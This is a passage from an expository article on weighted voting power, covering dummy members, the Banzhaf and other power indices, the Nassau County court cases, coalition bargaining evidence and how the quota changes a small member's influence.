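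This account may have the quota wrong. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), the New York Court of Appeals stated that Hempstead's supervisors could cast 49.6% of the board's vote and that the county charter allowed no town more than 50%. Hempstead's 62 votes are 53.9% of 115, but they match the court's figure if the total was 125. Hempstead had about 57% of the county's population, which would have entitled it to roughly 72 of 125 votes. The charter's limit would have cut these to 62, and the ten lost votes may still have counted towards the total.

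In that case a majority was 63 votes, and under [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2] nobody is a dummy. The two Hempstead supervisors together are one vote short, so even Glen Cove can complete their majority. Glen Cove is decisive in 3 of 32 cases and North Hempstead in 7. This is a reconstruction from percentages, but the figures fit well enough to cast doubt on the textbook account. An earlier allocation of 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes reportedly worked in the same way. The limit had removed six of the original 36 votes, but the majority stayed at 19. A quota of 16, a majority of the 30 votes actually cast, would have made three members dummies, whereas the quota of 19 made none.

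### What courts made of the argument

In his 1965 law review article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf argued that a legislator's voting power is the ability to affect whether a measure passes, rather than the number of votes the legislator casts. A plan that appears to distribute voting power by population can leave some small towns unable to affect any decision.

Two years later, Fuld adopted this standard in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, the case in which New York's highest court required computer analyses of weighted voting plans. He distinguished the power of a vote from influence over colleagues, which may come from expertise, wealth or a good reputation. The constitution requires the power of legislators' votes to roughly match population, but it does not require them to have equal influence over colleagues. Because voting power is theoretical, past votes are not evidence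 of it. Fuld also pointed out that a small town might do worse with its own representative than in a shared district. If several small towns elected one member of a board with districts of equal population, that member's vote would at least count.

The New York Court of Appeals struck down the Nassau County plan in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970) because Hempstead had most of the population but less than half of the votes. According to *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1993), a lower appeal court had found it unnecessary to hear evidence on whether each member could cast a decisive vote. The courts therefore never ruled on whether North Hempstead and the two cities were dummies.

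The county's next plan, in 1972, explicitly guaranteed every town and city some voting power. A computer analyst went through more than 2,000 combinations to find a suitable one, according to the New York Court of Appeals in *Franklin v. Krause*, and the result was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2]. A simple majority of the 130 votes would have been 66. At that quota the three smallest members would have been dummies, because any two of the three largest had at least 67 votes, while one of them with all the smaller members had at most 63. Raising the quota to 71 gave all three some power, because the two Hempstead supervisors, with 70 votes together, then needed one more member. Glen Cove and Long Beach each had 5.6% of the normalised Banzhaf power, with 1.8% and 2.3% of the population respectively. The court upheld the plan in 1973, although Hempstead, with 56% of the county's people, still could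 not pass anything alone.

New census figures led to another plan in 1982, [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let it stand in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984) because the US Supreme Court had dismissed an appeal against the previous plan. In the later *Jackson* case, an expert for the plaintiffs noted that Long Beach, with 7 votes, was decisive in three voting combinations, while Glen Cove, with 6, was decisive in only one.

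Glen Cove was almost a dummy. Its only swing came when the member with 30 votes, Oyster Bay with 22 and Long Beach with 7 voted yes and the others voted no. Those three had 59 votes, and Glen Cove's 6 brought the total to exactly the 65 needed. With 5 votes Glen Cove would have been a dummy, because no combination of the other members' votes added up to between 60 and 64.

The swing also required the two Hempstead supervisors to disagree, but the plaintiffs said that the two voted as a party bloc most, if not all, of the time. If they always voted together, the rule would in effect be [65; 58, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Glen Cove's 6 votes would bring the bloc to 64, one short of the quota, while Long Beach's 7 would be just enough. Glen Cove would then have no influence. The legal guarantee of some voting power therefore depended on two members from the same town acting independently.

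Before the *Jackson* case, the US Supreme Court had rejected the Banzhaf index in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). Three citywide officials on New York City's Board of Estimate had two votes each, and the presidents of the five boroughs had one each. Brooklyn therefore had the same representation as Staten Island, despite having about six times as many people. The city used the index to argue that the greatest difference from equal voting power was 30.8%. The Court preferred a calculation based on population per representative, which gave 78%, and found the board unconstitutional. It called the index theoretical and unrealistic for ignoring party, race and voting habits.

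The objection is reasonable for most Banzhaf values, because they count all combinations of votes as equally likely. It is much weaker for a value of zero, because a dummy has no influence however the others vote, whatever their party loyalties or voting habits. The Court did not address this difference, and no member of the Board of Estimate was a dummy. Felsenthal and Machover defend a priori power more generally by comparing it to equality before the law, which is worth having even though it does not make people equal in practice.

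In 1993, Judge Arthur Spatt of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York decided *Jackson* against Nassau County. He read the Supreme Court's decision as a rejection of weighted voting, although the county argued that the Supreme Court had considered only how to measure inequality. His other main objection was that the board's arithmetic was "completely incomprehensible to most citizens". A simple majority of 55 would have given Hempstead control of every vote, but the required 65 left its residents permanently underrepresented. Banzhaf had written to the court that the county was misapplying his index, and that the distribution of power would have been unconstitutional even if the county had applied it correctly.

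According to Nassau County's *History*, Spatt then ordered the board to appoint a commission to help design a replacement. A legislature with 19 separate districts took over in 1996. Weighted voting continued elsewhere in the state. *Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems*, a presentation from NYSAC, the association of New York's counties, describes a board in Columbia County whose 23 members share 3,535 votes. Its largest town, Kinderhook, has 13.7% of the population and 12.5% of the votes. The presentation explains that strictly proportional weights can exclude some members from power, so counties may need to adjust them.

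### How to test for a dummy

Checking every coalition is easy with six members but impractical with sixty. Listing the totals that the other members can form, without recording which members form them, is usually faster. The list starts with 0, the total when nobody votes yes. Each of the other members, taken in turn, contributes new totals equal to their weight plus each total already on the list. Any total that reaches the quota is dropped, because further members can only increase it.

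The table applies this to North Hempstead, which has 21 votes in [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. Those votes are decisive if some combination of the other members has a total of 37 to 57 votes.

| Members considered so far | Totals below 58 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First Hempstead supervisor (31) | 0, 31 |
| Second Hempstead supervisor (31) | 0, 31 |
| Oyster Bay (28) | 0, 28, 31 |
| Long Beach (2) | 0, 2, 28, 30, 31, 33 |
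| Glen Cove (2) | 0, 2, 4, 28, 30, 31, 32, 33, 35 |

The largest total on the final list is 35, so North Hempstead is a dummy. Long Beach and Glen Cove have fewer votes, so they are dummies too and need no separate test. Testing the member with the fewest votes is enough to find out whether a body has any dummies.

With whole-number weights, the list has at most q entries, so the work grows roughly with the number of members times the quota. If each state and the District of Columbia votes as a block, the US Electoral College has 51 members sharing 538 votes, with 270 needed to win. The method takes at most 50 × 270 = 13,500 additions for one member, although the other 50 can form more than a thousand trillion coalitions. If the list also records the number of ways to reach each total, it gives the number of swings, as Mann and Shapley's method does.

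The method becomes slow when the weights are very large or have many decimal places. Adding one digit to every weight can make the list ten times as long, even though the weights take barely more space to write down. With 60 members and 20-digit weights, nearly every coalition could have a different total, so using the list might save almost no work compared with checking every coalition.

The difficulty comes from *subset sum*, a standard computer science problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target. Any such problem can be turned into a test for a dummy. The numbers become members' weights, one more member is added with a single vote, and the quota is set one above the target. The extra member is decisive only if some of the other weights add up exactly to the target. Luxembourg in 1958 is an example, since it could be decisive only if some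 of the numbers 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 added up to 11.

A fast method for detecting dummies in every weighted game would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem quickly. Subset sum is *NP-complete*, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Calculating a member's exact power is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any, since a dummy is a member with an index of zero. Aziz and colleagues cite proofs that the Shapley-Shubik index is *#P-complete*, which means that calculating it is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, and that the Banzhaf index is NP-hard. They also report that many available methods, including estimates from random samples of coalitions, work well in practice. But a sample cannot prove that a member is a dummy. If a member's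 only swing requires 50 other members to vote yes, even a million random coalitions would almost certainly miss it.

A single swing proves that a member is not a dummy, and anyone can check it by adding up a few weights. Proving that a member is a dummy requires showing that the member has no swing in any coalition. Sometimes a short argument is enough, such as the even numbers in Luxembourg's case or the two-vote shortfall in the textbook version of Nassau County, but no known method finds such an argument for every game.

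## When does a small member have as much influence as a large one?

Two members have equal influence if swapping one for the other never changes a result. This can happen even when one has many times the other's votes. For a larger member i and a smaller member j, the exact condition is:

i and j have equal influence if and only if no set of the remaining members has a total weight of at least q − wi but less than q − wj.

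A set of the remaining members whose total falls in this range would win with i's votes but lose with j's. When that set votes yes, i is decisive whether or not j joins it, and j is never decisive. For every other set, i and j have the same number of swings. The larger member, i, therefore has two more swings than j for each set in the range, and the same number as j if there are no such sets.

### Three members and the balance of power

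Under simple majority, three members have equal power whenever each has less than half the votes. Any two of them then have more than half together, so every pair can win, as in the 48/37/15 council.

Part of this result holds for larger bodies. If nobody can win or block alone, the three heaviest members all have some power. Suppose the third-heaviest were a dummy. Everyone lighter would be a dummy too, so only the two heaviest could affect the result. Then either at least one of them could win alone, or both would have to agree, so each could block alone. Both possibilities contradict the starting assumption.

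With more than three members, equal power is no longer guaranteed. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example in which four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes and a majority is 15. Any two of the first three members can win, so the member with 6 votes has as much power as the one with 12. The member with 2 votes is a dummy, because it and the largest member together have only 14 votes.

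West Germany's Free Democrats are a well-known case of a small party between two large ones. After the 1969 election, the Christian Democrats had 242 of the 496 full voting seats in parliament, the Social Democrats 224 and the Free Democrats 30. Any two parties together had a majority. The Free Democrats, with 6% of the seats, joined the Social Democrats and made Willy Brandt chancellor, although the Christian Democrats were the largest group. In 1982 they changed sides between elections, and Helmut Kohl replaced Brandt's successor.

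Under the voting rule alone, such a party is only as powerful as each of the other two, because any of the three can decide the outcome when the other two disagree. People often say that it "holds the balance", as if it were stronger than they are. The Free Democrats were so often decisive because their two larger rivals usually opposed each other. From 1966 to 1969 those rivals governed together, and the Free Democrats were left out of government.

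### A party with 2 seats and a party with 16

The example [65; 47, 46, 17, 16, 2] comes from the Scottish Parliament elected in 2007. The textbook chapter *Calculating Power* names the parties and goes through every winning coalition.

| Party | Seats | Votes the others must supply | Swings out of 16 | Normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish National Party | 47 | 18 to 64 | 9 | 33.3% |
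| Labour | 46 | 19 to 64 | 7 | 25.9% |
| Conservatives | 17 | 48 to 64 | 5 | 18.5% |
| Liberal Democrats | 16 | 49 to 64 | 3 | 11.1% |
| Greens | 2 | 63 or 64 | 3 | 11.1% |

The Liberal Democrats have 14 more seats than the Greens. The extra seats would help only if some combination of the three larger parties had between 49 and 62 votes. Those parties can form only totals of 0, 17, 46, 47, 63, 64, 93 and 110, so the extra seats never help.

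The Conservatives have one more seat than the Liberal Democrats, which gives them two more swings. Labour and the Greens together have 48 votes, so they reach exactly 65 with the Conservatives but are one short with the Liberal Democrats.

The example leaves out one independent member, Margo MacDonald. The Scottish Parliament's *2007 Election Results* list her alongside the same party totals, which makes 129 members instead of 128, but a majority is still 65. Including her raises the number of ways the others can vote from 16 to 32. The parties then have 18, 14, 10, 6 and 6 swings, so their Banzhaf indices stay the same and the Greens still equal the Liberal Democrats. MacDonald is decisive in two of the 32 cases, when the others in favour have exactly 64 votes.

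### Why equal power is common

Small bodies often have members with equal power because few different weighted voting games are possible with so few members. For quotas above half, *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) lists 2 games for two members, 5 for three, 14 for four, 62 for five, 566 for six and 11,971 for seven.

Every division of votes among four members corresponds to one of the 14 games. In 13 of them, at least two members have equal, nonzero power. The other is a dictatorship with three dummies. Four members can therefore never have four different amounts of power, whatever their weights.

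These counts do not show how often each game occurs in practice. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, studied 240 parliaments without a majority party in 14 countries, mostly European, between 1946 and 2001. In the most common pattern, which occurred in 36 cases, three parties had equal power and any others had none. On average, the largest of the three had 44% of the seats, the second 39% and the smallest 12%.

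### Can a lighter member have more power than a heavier one?

On the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, a lighter member can equal a heavier one but never exceed it. Researchers call this property *local monotonicity*.

Two less common indices lack this property because they count only minimal winning coalitions. The *Deegan-Packel index* of 1978 treats these coalitions as equally likely and assumes that the members of whichever one forms divide a prize equally. The *Holler-Packel index* of 1983, also called the Public Good index, assumes that each of those members enjoys the whole benefit, as with a public good. It counts how many minimal winning coalitions each member belongs to and rescales the results to sum to 1.

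Napel shows the problem with the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. Its minimal winning coalitions are AB, ACD, ACE, ADE and BCDE.

| Member | Votes | Minimal winning coalitions | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 4 | 26.7% | 30% | 44% |
| B | 20 | 2 | 13.3% | 15% | 20% |
| C, D and E, each | 15 | 3 | 20% | 18.3% | 12% |

B has more votes than C but a lower value on both of the newer indices. B has five swings and C has three, but three of B's swings are in the coalitions ABC, ABD and ABE, which are not minimal because A and B would win without the third member. Leaving these out reduces B's count to two, while C keeps all three.

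According to *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (2014), Felsenthal and Machover call any measure of a priori power "pathological" if it gives a smaller member more power than a larger one, and they would disqualify it. The simple justification is that the larger member could replace the smaller one in any winning coalition without making it lose.

Holler and Napel (2003) disagree in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, arguing that coalitions with an unnecessary member form through luck, tradition or similar preferences, not because of power. They also argue that an index which always favours the heavier member is useless for finding out when extra votes fail to bring extra power, which someone designing a voting rule might want to know. On the Holler-Packel index, a heavier member can score lower than a lighter one only if at least five members have some power.

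Holler and Napel (2004) note that the normalised Banzhaf index also fails two of the four monotonicity conditions in the literature, though it satisfies local monotonicity. The absolute Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index satisfy all four.

Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, would keep the Holler-Packel index. He accepts that its odd results may identify special games, but has seen no convincing explanation of what is special about them. Mixing the index with others can give it local monotonicity, but *The cost of getting local monotonicity* finds that the mixtures with this property are closer to the Banzhaf index than to the Holler-Packel index.

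Felsenthal and Machover have the better case about influence over a yes-or-no vote. When A, B and C vote yes, B could defeat the proposal by switching, but C could not. An index that leaves out this case misses part of B's influence. Holler and Napel are more convincing when they say that actual behaviour can favour a lighter member. If some coalitions are much more likely than others, a small party with the right allies can be decisive more often than a larger one, but that advantage comes from the members' preferences rather than the voting rule.

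### What can a small member get from a prize?

Members with equal influence over a vote may still get unequal shares when the winners have something to divide. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced to game theory in 1969, is one way to calculate the shares. Any winning coalition could take the whole prize, so it can object to a division that gives its members less. The size of its objection is the part of the prize its members would not get. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest objection as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on.

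In the five-member game above, A gets 37.5% of the prize, B gets 25%, and C, D and E get 12.5% each, so every minimal winning coalition has 62.5%. If B gave one percentage point to A, the coalition BCDE would have only 61.5% and a stronger reason to object. A dummy gets nothing, while each member of the 48/37/15 council gets a third.

Napel considers the nucleolus a compelling measure of power when members bargain over a surplus, and cites a 2016 study by García-Valiñas and colleagues that supports it with evidence from the European Union.

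Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, model the bargaining itself. A randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a dollar, and the members vote. If the proposal fails, another random member makes a new one. Members accept any offer worth at least what they expect to get if bargaining continues. The proposer keeps the remainder, so they look for the cheapest winning coalition.

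Suppose a member with one vote would accept 2 cents for its support and a member with two votes wants 5. Two single-vote members provide the same number of votes for 4 cents, so proposers would avoid the two-vote member. This competition usually makes the price of a member's support proportional to its weight, and each member's expected share is then proportional to weight too.

This result uses the smallest whole-number weights that describe the game, not the votes members actually cast, so the 48/37/15 council is still [2; 1, 1, 1]. The proposer offers one partner a third of the dollar and keeps two thirds, so before the proposer is known, each member expects a third.

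In larger games, small members usually do better in this model than on the power indices. An earlier version of the paper, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), compares the two:

| Game | Member | Expected share | Shapley-Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] | Largest | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| | Each of the others | 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] | Largest | 44.4% | 66.7% | 75% |
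| | Each of the others | 11.1% | 6.7% | 5% |

The indices include every coalition, however much its members would demand to join. In the model, a large member that demands too much gets no offers.

Very light members can even expect more than their share of the weight, because every member is equally likely to propose. Snyder and colleagues apply this to the six-member Council of Ministers of 1958, where Luxembourg was a dummy. The smallest whole-number weights are 2 for each large state, 1 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 0 for Luxembourg, with a quota of 6. A proposer must give other members 5/42 of the prize for each unit of weight they contribute. When Luxembourg proposes, it gives away 30/42 for six units and keeps 12/42. It proposes one time in six, so its expected share is 2/42, or about 4.8%. This share comes entirely from the right to propose, because no proposer needs Luxembourg's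 vote.

If the model is right, giving countries votes in proportion to population would divide benefits roughly fairly, and Penrose's square-root rule would be the wrong guide for dividing money. Gelman and colleagues also defend proportional weights, but they base their argument on election results.

### Evidence from coalition governments

Cabinet posts are a convenient test because coalition parties divide a limited number of them. Under *Gamson's law*, named after the sociologist William Gamson, each party gets posts in proportion to the seats it contributes to the government. In the bargaining model, by contrast, a coalition partner's share depends on its smallest whole-number weight, and the party that puts the government together gets a large bonus.

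Ansolabehere and colleagues found evidence for both parts of the model. A partner's share of posts rose roughly one for one with its share of the total weight in parliament. The party forming the government received about 15 percentage points more than its weight would predict, or roughly two extra ministries. In the 36 parliaments with three equal parties, it got 63% of the posts on average, close to the two thirds the model predicts and well above an equal split. Across all parliaments, however, the bonus was a third of what the model implies, or about half if the prime minister counts as three posts.

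The smallest party rarely received this bonus, even though it had as much voting power as the largest. It formed the government in only one of the 36 cases, compared with 26 for the largest party.

In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu reject the bonus altogether. Using data from the same research project, they show that posts in three-party parliaments closely follow seats, as Gamson's law implies. Parties forming governments get more because they are usually larger. They also argue that the data are circular. News archives seldom record which party led the negotiations, so researchers had to judge this afterwards, when they already knew who had become prime minister. Only 143 of the 329 governments in the data were minimal winning coalitions, the only kind that should form in the model.

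The disagreement is partly about how to measure a party's strength. Ansolabehere and colleagues also find almost no bonus when they measure strength by each party's share of the government's seats and count all posts equally. They consider seats the wrong measure because a party's bargaining position depends on which coalitions can win. But Laver and colleagues report that when Paul Warwick and James Druckman included both seats and bargaining position in the same analysis in 2006, seats predicted posts better.

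Gamson's law and the bargaining model make very different predictions for a small party that holds the balance of power. In 1969 the Free Democrats contributed 30 of the new coalition's 254 seats. Under Gamson's law they would have received 12% of the posts, and under the bargaining model a third. They received three of about fifteen ministries, including foreign affairs and the interior. The wider evidence is closer to Gamson's law, so a small party's equal power to make or break a government does not seem to bring it an equal share of the posts. The number of posts does not measure how much such a party changes the government's policies.

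## How do the majority requirement and the default outcome change a small member's power?

Changing the quota can give a small member influence or take it away, even if nobody's weight changes. In Nassau County's 1972 plan, a quota of 71 instead of 66 gave the three smallest members some power. But a higher quota does not always help, and a small member's power can disappear at one quota and return at the next.

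*Randomized decision rules in voting games* (Berg and Holler, 1986) discusses four members with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. The table gives each member's swings as the quota rises from a bare majority of 6 votes to all 10. With four members, each swing adds 1/8 to a member's Banzhaf index.

| Quota | Swings, 4 votes | Swings, 3 votes | Swings, 2 votes | Swings, 1 vote | Smallest member's Banzhaf index | Same, normalised |
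|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 10% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 25% |

The smallest member is a dummy at a quota of 9 because the others can form totals of 5, 6, 7 and 9, but not 8.

A small member can lose and regain power several times as the quota rises. Luxembourg would have been a dummy at every even quota in the 1958 Council of Ministers, because it was the only state with an odd number of votes. At quotas from 9 to 17, it would have had 6, 0, 6, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 1 swings respectively.

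A member can lose all its influence even when it has almost as many votes as each of the others. Suppose three members have 101, 100 and 99 votes, which gives them equal power under simple majority. If a proposal needs more than two thirds of the votes, the quota is 201. The first two members have 201 together and every other pair falls short, so the third member is a dummy despite having 33% of the votes. Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues prove in *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions* that nearly equal weights usually bring equal power, except when the quota is close to a multiple of the average weight.

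### How far can a change of quota move a member's power?

In *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games*, Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues calculated how much a change of quota can alter a member's power on the Shapley-Shubik index. The power of the lightest of n members can change by at most 1/n, the difference between an equal share and no power. The limit for the i-th lightest member is 1/(n − i + 1), because every heavier member has at least as much power and the values add up to 1. For the heaviest member, the limit is 1 − 1/n, because it always has at least 1/n of the power and can have all of it.

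The lightest member's Banzhaf index is at most C(n − 1, k) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of members, k is half of n − 1, rounded down, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other members. With five members, the limit is 6/16, or 3/8.

Changing the quota by one vote can be enough to reach both limits. In [5; 2, 2, 2, 2, 1], any three members can pass a proposal, so the lightest member has the same power as the others, 3/8 on the Banzhaf index and 1/5 on the Shapley-Shubik index. If the quota rises to 6, three of the heavier members can still pass a proposal, but two of them and the lightest are one vote short, so the lightest member becomes a dummy. This is an extreme case, but experiments in the journal version, *Manipulating the quota in weighted voting games* (2012), also show that small changes in the quota can have a significant effect.

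Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota*, looked for the quota that gives a member the most power. If the votes total W, the Shapley-Shubik index of a member i with wi votes is highest when the quota is W − wi + 1. This is the lowest quota that gives i a veto, because the other members cannot reach it without i. A quota one vote lower is often the worst for a small member. In the four-member example, the member with 2 votes has an index of 1/3 at a quota of 9, its highest value, and 1/12 at a quota of 8, its joint lowest.

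The quota matters much less in some bodies. In another example from Zick and colleagues, 20 members have widely varying weights, and one of them has 23 of the 439 votes, or 5.2%. That member's Shapley-Shubik index stays very close to 5.2% at any quota between roughly 25% and 75% of the votes.

Zuckerman and colleagues also found a simple test for whether any quota would make a given member a dummy. With the other members ordered from lightest to heaviest, such a quota exists if and only if one of them has more votes than the given member and everyone earlier in the order combined. A quota equal to that heavier member's weight then works, because anyone with at least that many votes can pass a proposal alone, while all the lighter members together cannot.

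That quota may be less than half the votes. But quotas of q and W − q + 1 always give every member the same number of swings, and at least one of the two is a majority, so a member that is a dummy under some quota is also a dummy under a majority quota. In the four-member example, the smallest member has 1 vote and the others have 2, 3 and 4. The first of these has more votes than the smallest member, so a quota of 2 makes the smallest member a dummy, and so does a quota of 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. For the member with 2 votes, the others have 1, 3 and 4. None of these has more votes than the 2-vote member plus all the members listed before it, so no quota can make the 2-vote member a dummy.

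The test needs only a few additions, even in a large body, so excluding a member is easy for someone who can choose any quota. Choosing between two particular quotas can be much harder. Zuckerman and colleagues prove that deciding which of the two gives a member more power, even if they differ by a single vote, is *PP-complete*, and so at least as hard as every NP problem.

### Equal power under unanimity

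If the quota is so high that the other members cannot reach it without the lightest one, every member has a veto. The weights then no longer matter, and each of the n members has 1/n of the power on both the Shapley-Shubik and the normalised Banzhaf index. But each member is decisive only when all the others vote yes, which is one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways the others can vote. With 20 members, that is one in 524,288.

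In the four-member table, the smallest member's normalised index triples from 8.3% to 25% when the rule changes from a bare majority to unanimity. Its Banzhaf index is 1/8 under both rules, so it is no more likely to change a result. Its normalised share rises because the other members' Banzhaf indices fall, with the largest member's dropping from 5/8 to 1/8. In many bodies, unanimity lowers the small member's Banzhaf index too. Under unanimity in 1958, Luxembourg would have had an equal sixth of the normalised power, but its Banzhaf index would have been 1/32, compared with 6/32 at a quota of 9.

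### Power to prevent and power to initiate

A member with a veto is very good at stopping proposals and may be very bad at getting them passed. The Banzhaf index combines the two abilities. Coleman measured them separately:

Power to prevent action = the member's swings ÷ the number of winning coalitions

Power to initiate action = the member's swings ÷ the number of losing coalitions

A member's power to prevent is the probability that it could defeat a proposal that is about to pass, and its power to initiate is the probability that it could save one that is about to fail. Both formulas assume that all coalitions are equally likely. Coleman also measured the *power of a collectivity to act*, which is the share of all 2ⁿ coalitions that win.

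The table applies these measures to the member with one vote in the four-member example.

| Quota | Winning coalitions out of 16 | Body's power to act | Smallest member's power to prevent | Smallest member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 44% | 1/7 = 14% | 1/9 = 11% |
| 7 | 5 | 31% | 1/5 = 20% | 1/11 = 9% |
| 8 | 3 | 19% | 1/3 = 33% | 1/13 = 8% |
| 9 | 2 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 6% | 1/1 = 100% | 1/15 = 7% |

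At a quota of 6, the smallest member is about as able to rescue a failing proposal as to defeat a passing one. Under unanimity, it can defeat any passing proposal but can rescue only one failing proposal in 15. Its Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of the share of passing proposals it can defeat and the share of failing proposals it can rescue, and equals 1/8 under both rules.

Napel considers Coleman's measures inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf index. This is correct for comparing members under one rule, since each member's swings are divided by the same number. But that number changes with the quota, so the measures add information when a body is choosing between rules.

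### What happens if a vote fails?

A failed vote usually leaves things as they are, so a high quota favours members who like the status quo. The EU's Council of Ministers kept its quota at about 71% of the votes as it grew. According to Lindner's *Preference Aggregation versus Truth-tracking* (2005), the Council's power to act, meaning the share of possible yes-or-no vote combinations that pass a proposal, fell from 21.9% with six members in 1958 to 7.8% with 15 in 1995. The rule agreed in the Treaty of Nice for 27 members would have reduced it to 1.7%.

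In 1973, Luxembourg mainly gained the power to block decisions. It had five swings, and of the 512 possible coalitions, 75 could win and 437 could not. Its power to prevent was therefore 5/75, or 6.7%, and its power to initiate was 5/437, or 1.1%.

Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's voting rules nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlargement further reduced its power to act. The Council originally had 11 members, and a decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If abstentions are ignored, 2.8% of possible coalitions could win. After the Council grew to 15 members and the requirement rose to nine votes, that share fell to 2.6%.

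In [90; 48, 37, 15], every member has a veto. The third member can therefore always keep the status quo, so if it prefers no change, it is as secure as a dictator. To change the status quo, it needs both of the others to agree, and it can only use its veto to bargain.

Coleman's two measures swap if a proposal takes effect unless enough members reject it. Suppose the four members with 10 votes need all 10 to reject a proposal. A single vote in favour is then enough to pass it, so the quota for action is 1 instead of 10. The smallest member's power to initiate rises from 1/15 to 100%, and its power to prevent falls from 100% to 1/15. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik values do not change, because every member has the same number of swings at both quotas.

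Lindner calls this a "rule of individual initiative", a term from Rae, and gives the example of a fire alarm, which anyone can set off. Coleman mentions water pollution, which is hard to restrain because stopping it takes collective action.

International trade rules have used both defaults for settling disputes. Before 1995, countries all had to agree to adopt a panel's ruling, so the losing country could block it. Members of the World Trade Organization now adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it, so the winning country can prevent its rejection.

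The default also affects members with no influence. At a quota of 9 in the four-member example, the smallest member is a dummy, and a proposal passes in one eighth of cases if the others vote at random. The dummy therefore gets the result it wants seven times out of eight when it opposes a proposal, but only one time in eight when it supports one.

### Rules that leave nobody powerless

*Proportional-chance voting* gives every member some influence by drawing one member at random, with probability equal to its share of the votes, and letting it decide. In the 52/45/3 council, the third member is a dummy under simple majority, but here it would have a 3% chance of deciding each vote. This chance does not depend on the quota or on how the others vote.

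The drawback is that the third member will sometimes overrule members with the other 97% of the votes. A proposal's probability of passing equals its share of the votes, so one with 90% support still fails one time in ten. Two votes on the same proposal can also have different results, which gives the losing side a reason to ask for another draw.

Di Giannatale and Passarelli (2012), in *Voting Chances Instead of Voting Weights*, propose a related method that assigns voting rights at random. They argue that ordinary weighted voting often cannot match members' political power to their economic power. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord (2021) proposed proportional-chance voting for decisions under moral uncertainty, when someone does not know which moral theory is right. With this method, even a theory the person considers unlikely keeps some influence.

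Another method is to keep ordinary voting but draw the quota at random. If every quota from half the votes to all of them is equally likely, each member's average Banzhaf index equals its share of the votes. Over the five quotas in the first table, the four members have 16, 12, 8 and 4 swings, which are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total. The swings must be averaged before normalising, because averaging the five normalised values would give the smallest member 11.2% instead of 10%. Berg and Holler credit Shapley with proving in 1962 that average power equals vote share for the Shapley-Shubik index, and Dubey and Shapley with extending the result to the Banzhaf index in 1979.

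The proof is short if quotas below half are included. Suppose each whole number from 1 to W is equally likely to be the quota, and the other members cast s votes in favour. Member i is decisive if the quota is between s + 1 and s + wi. These are wi of the W possible quotas, so member i is decisive with probability wi/W, however the others vote. Leaving out the low quotas does not change the average over all combinations of votes, because each low quota gives the same number of swings as a corresponding high one.

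When the quota is drawn at random from majority quotas only, a proposal with 60% support passes one time in five, and one with 75% support passes half the time. Only unanimous support guarantees success, so the rule strongly favours the status quo. A small member also has no influence over a proposal that most of the votes are firmly against. Including quotas below 50% would remove the bias towards the status quo, but a proposal would then pass with a probability equal to its support, as under proportional-chance voting.

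Berg and Holler discuss other objections. Simple majority minimises members' total expected disappointment, according to a 1972 proof by Curtis, and some people believe that a majority should always prevail. Berg and Holler reply that parliaments already require larger majorities for some decisions, such as constitutional amendments, but they hesitate to treat this as support for a lottery.

The lottery can use only some of the quotas and still give members swings in proportion to their votes. In the four-member example, a coin toss between quotas of 6 and 8 gives the members 8, 6, 4 and 2 swings. If all coalitions are equally likely, proposals pass 31% of the time with the coin toss, compared with 22.5% when all five quotas are possible and 44% under simple majority.

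## How common are powerless members, and do they disappear in large bodies?

Powerless members, or dummies, are common in small bodies. If votes are divided at random among three, four or five members who decide by simple majority, at least two thirds of the resulting bodies have a dummy. Dummies become rare as membership grows, as long as nobody has a large share of the votes. But one large member, or a coincidence in the numbers, can leave a small member without power in a body of any size.

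### How often does a small body have a dummy?

Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013), in *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, calculated how often a member with votes is a dummy, and called the probability "surprisingly high". Barthélémy and Martin (2020), in *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games*, extended this work from bodies of three to five members to bodies of up to 15, and found that the probability depends heavily on the quota.

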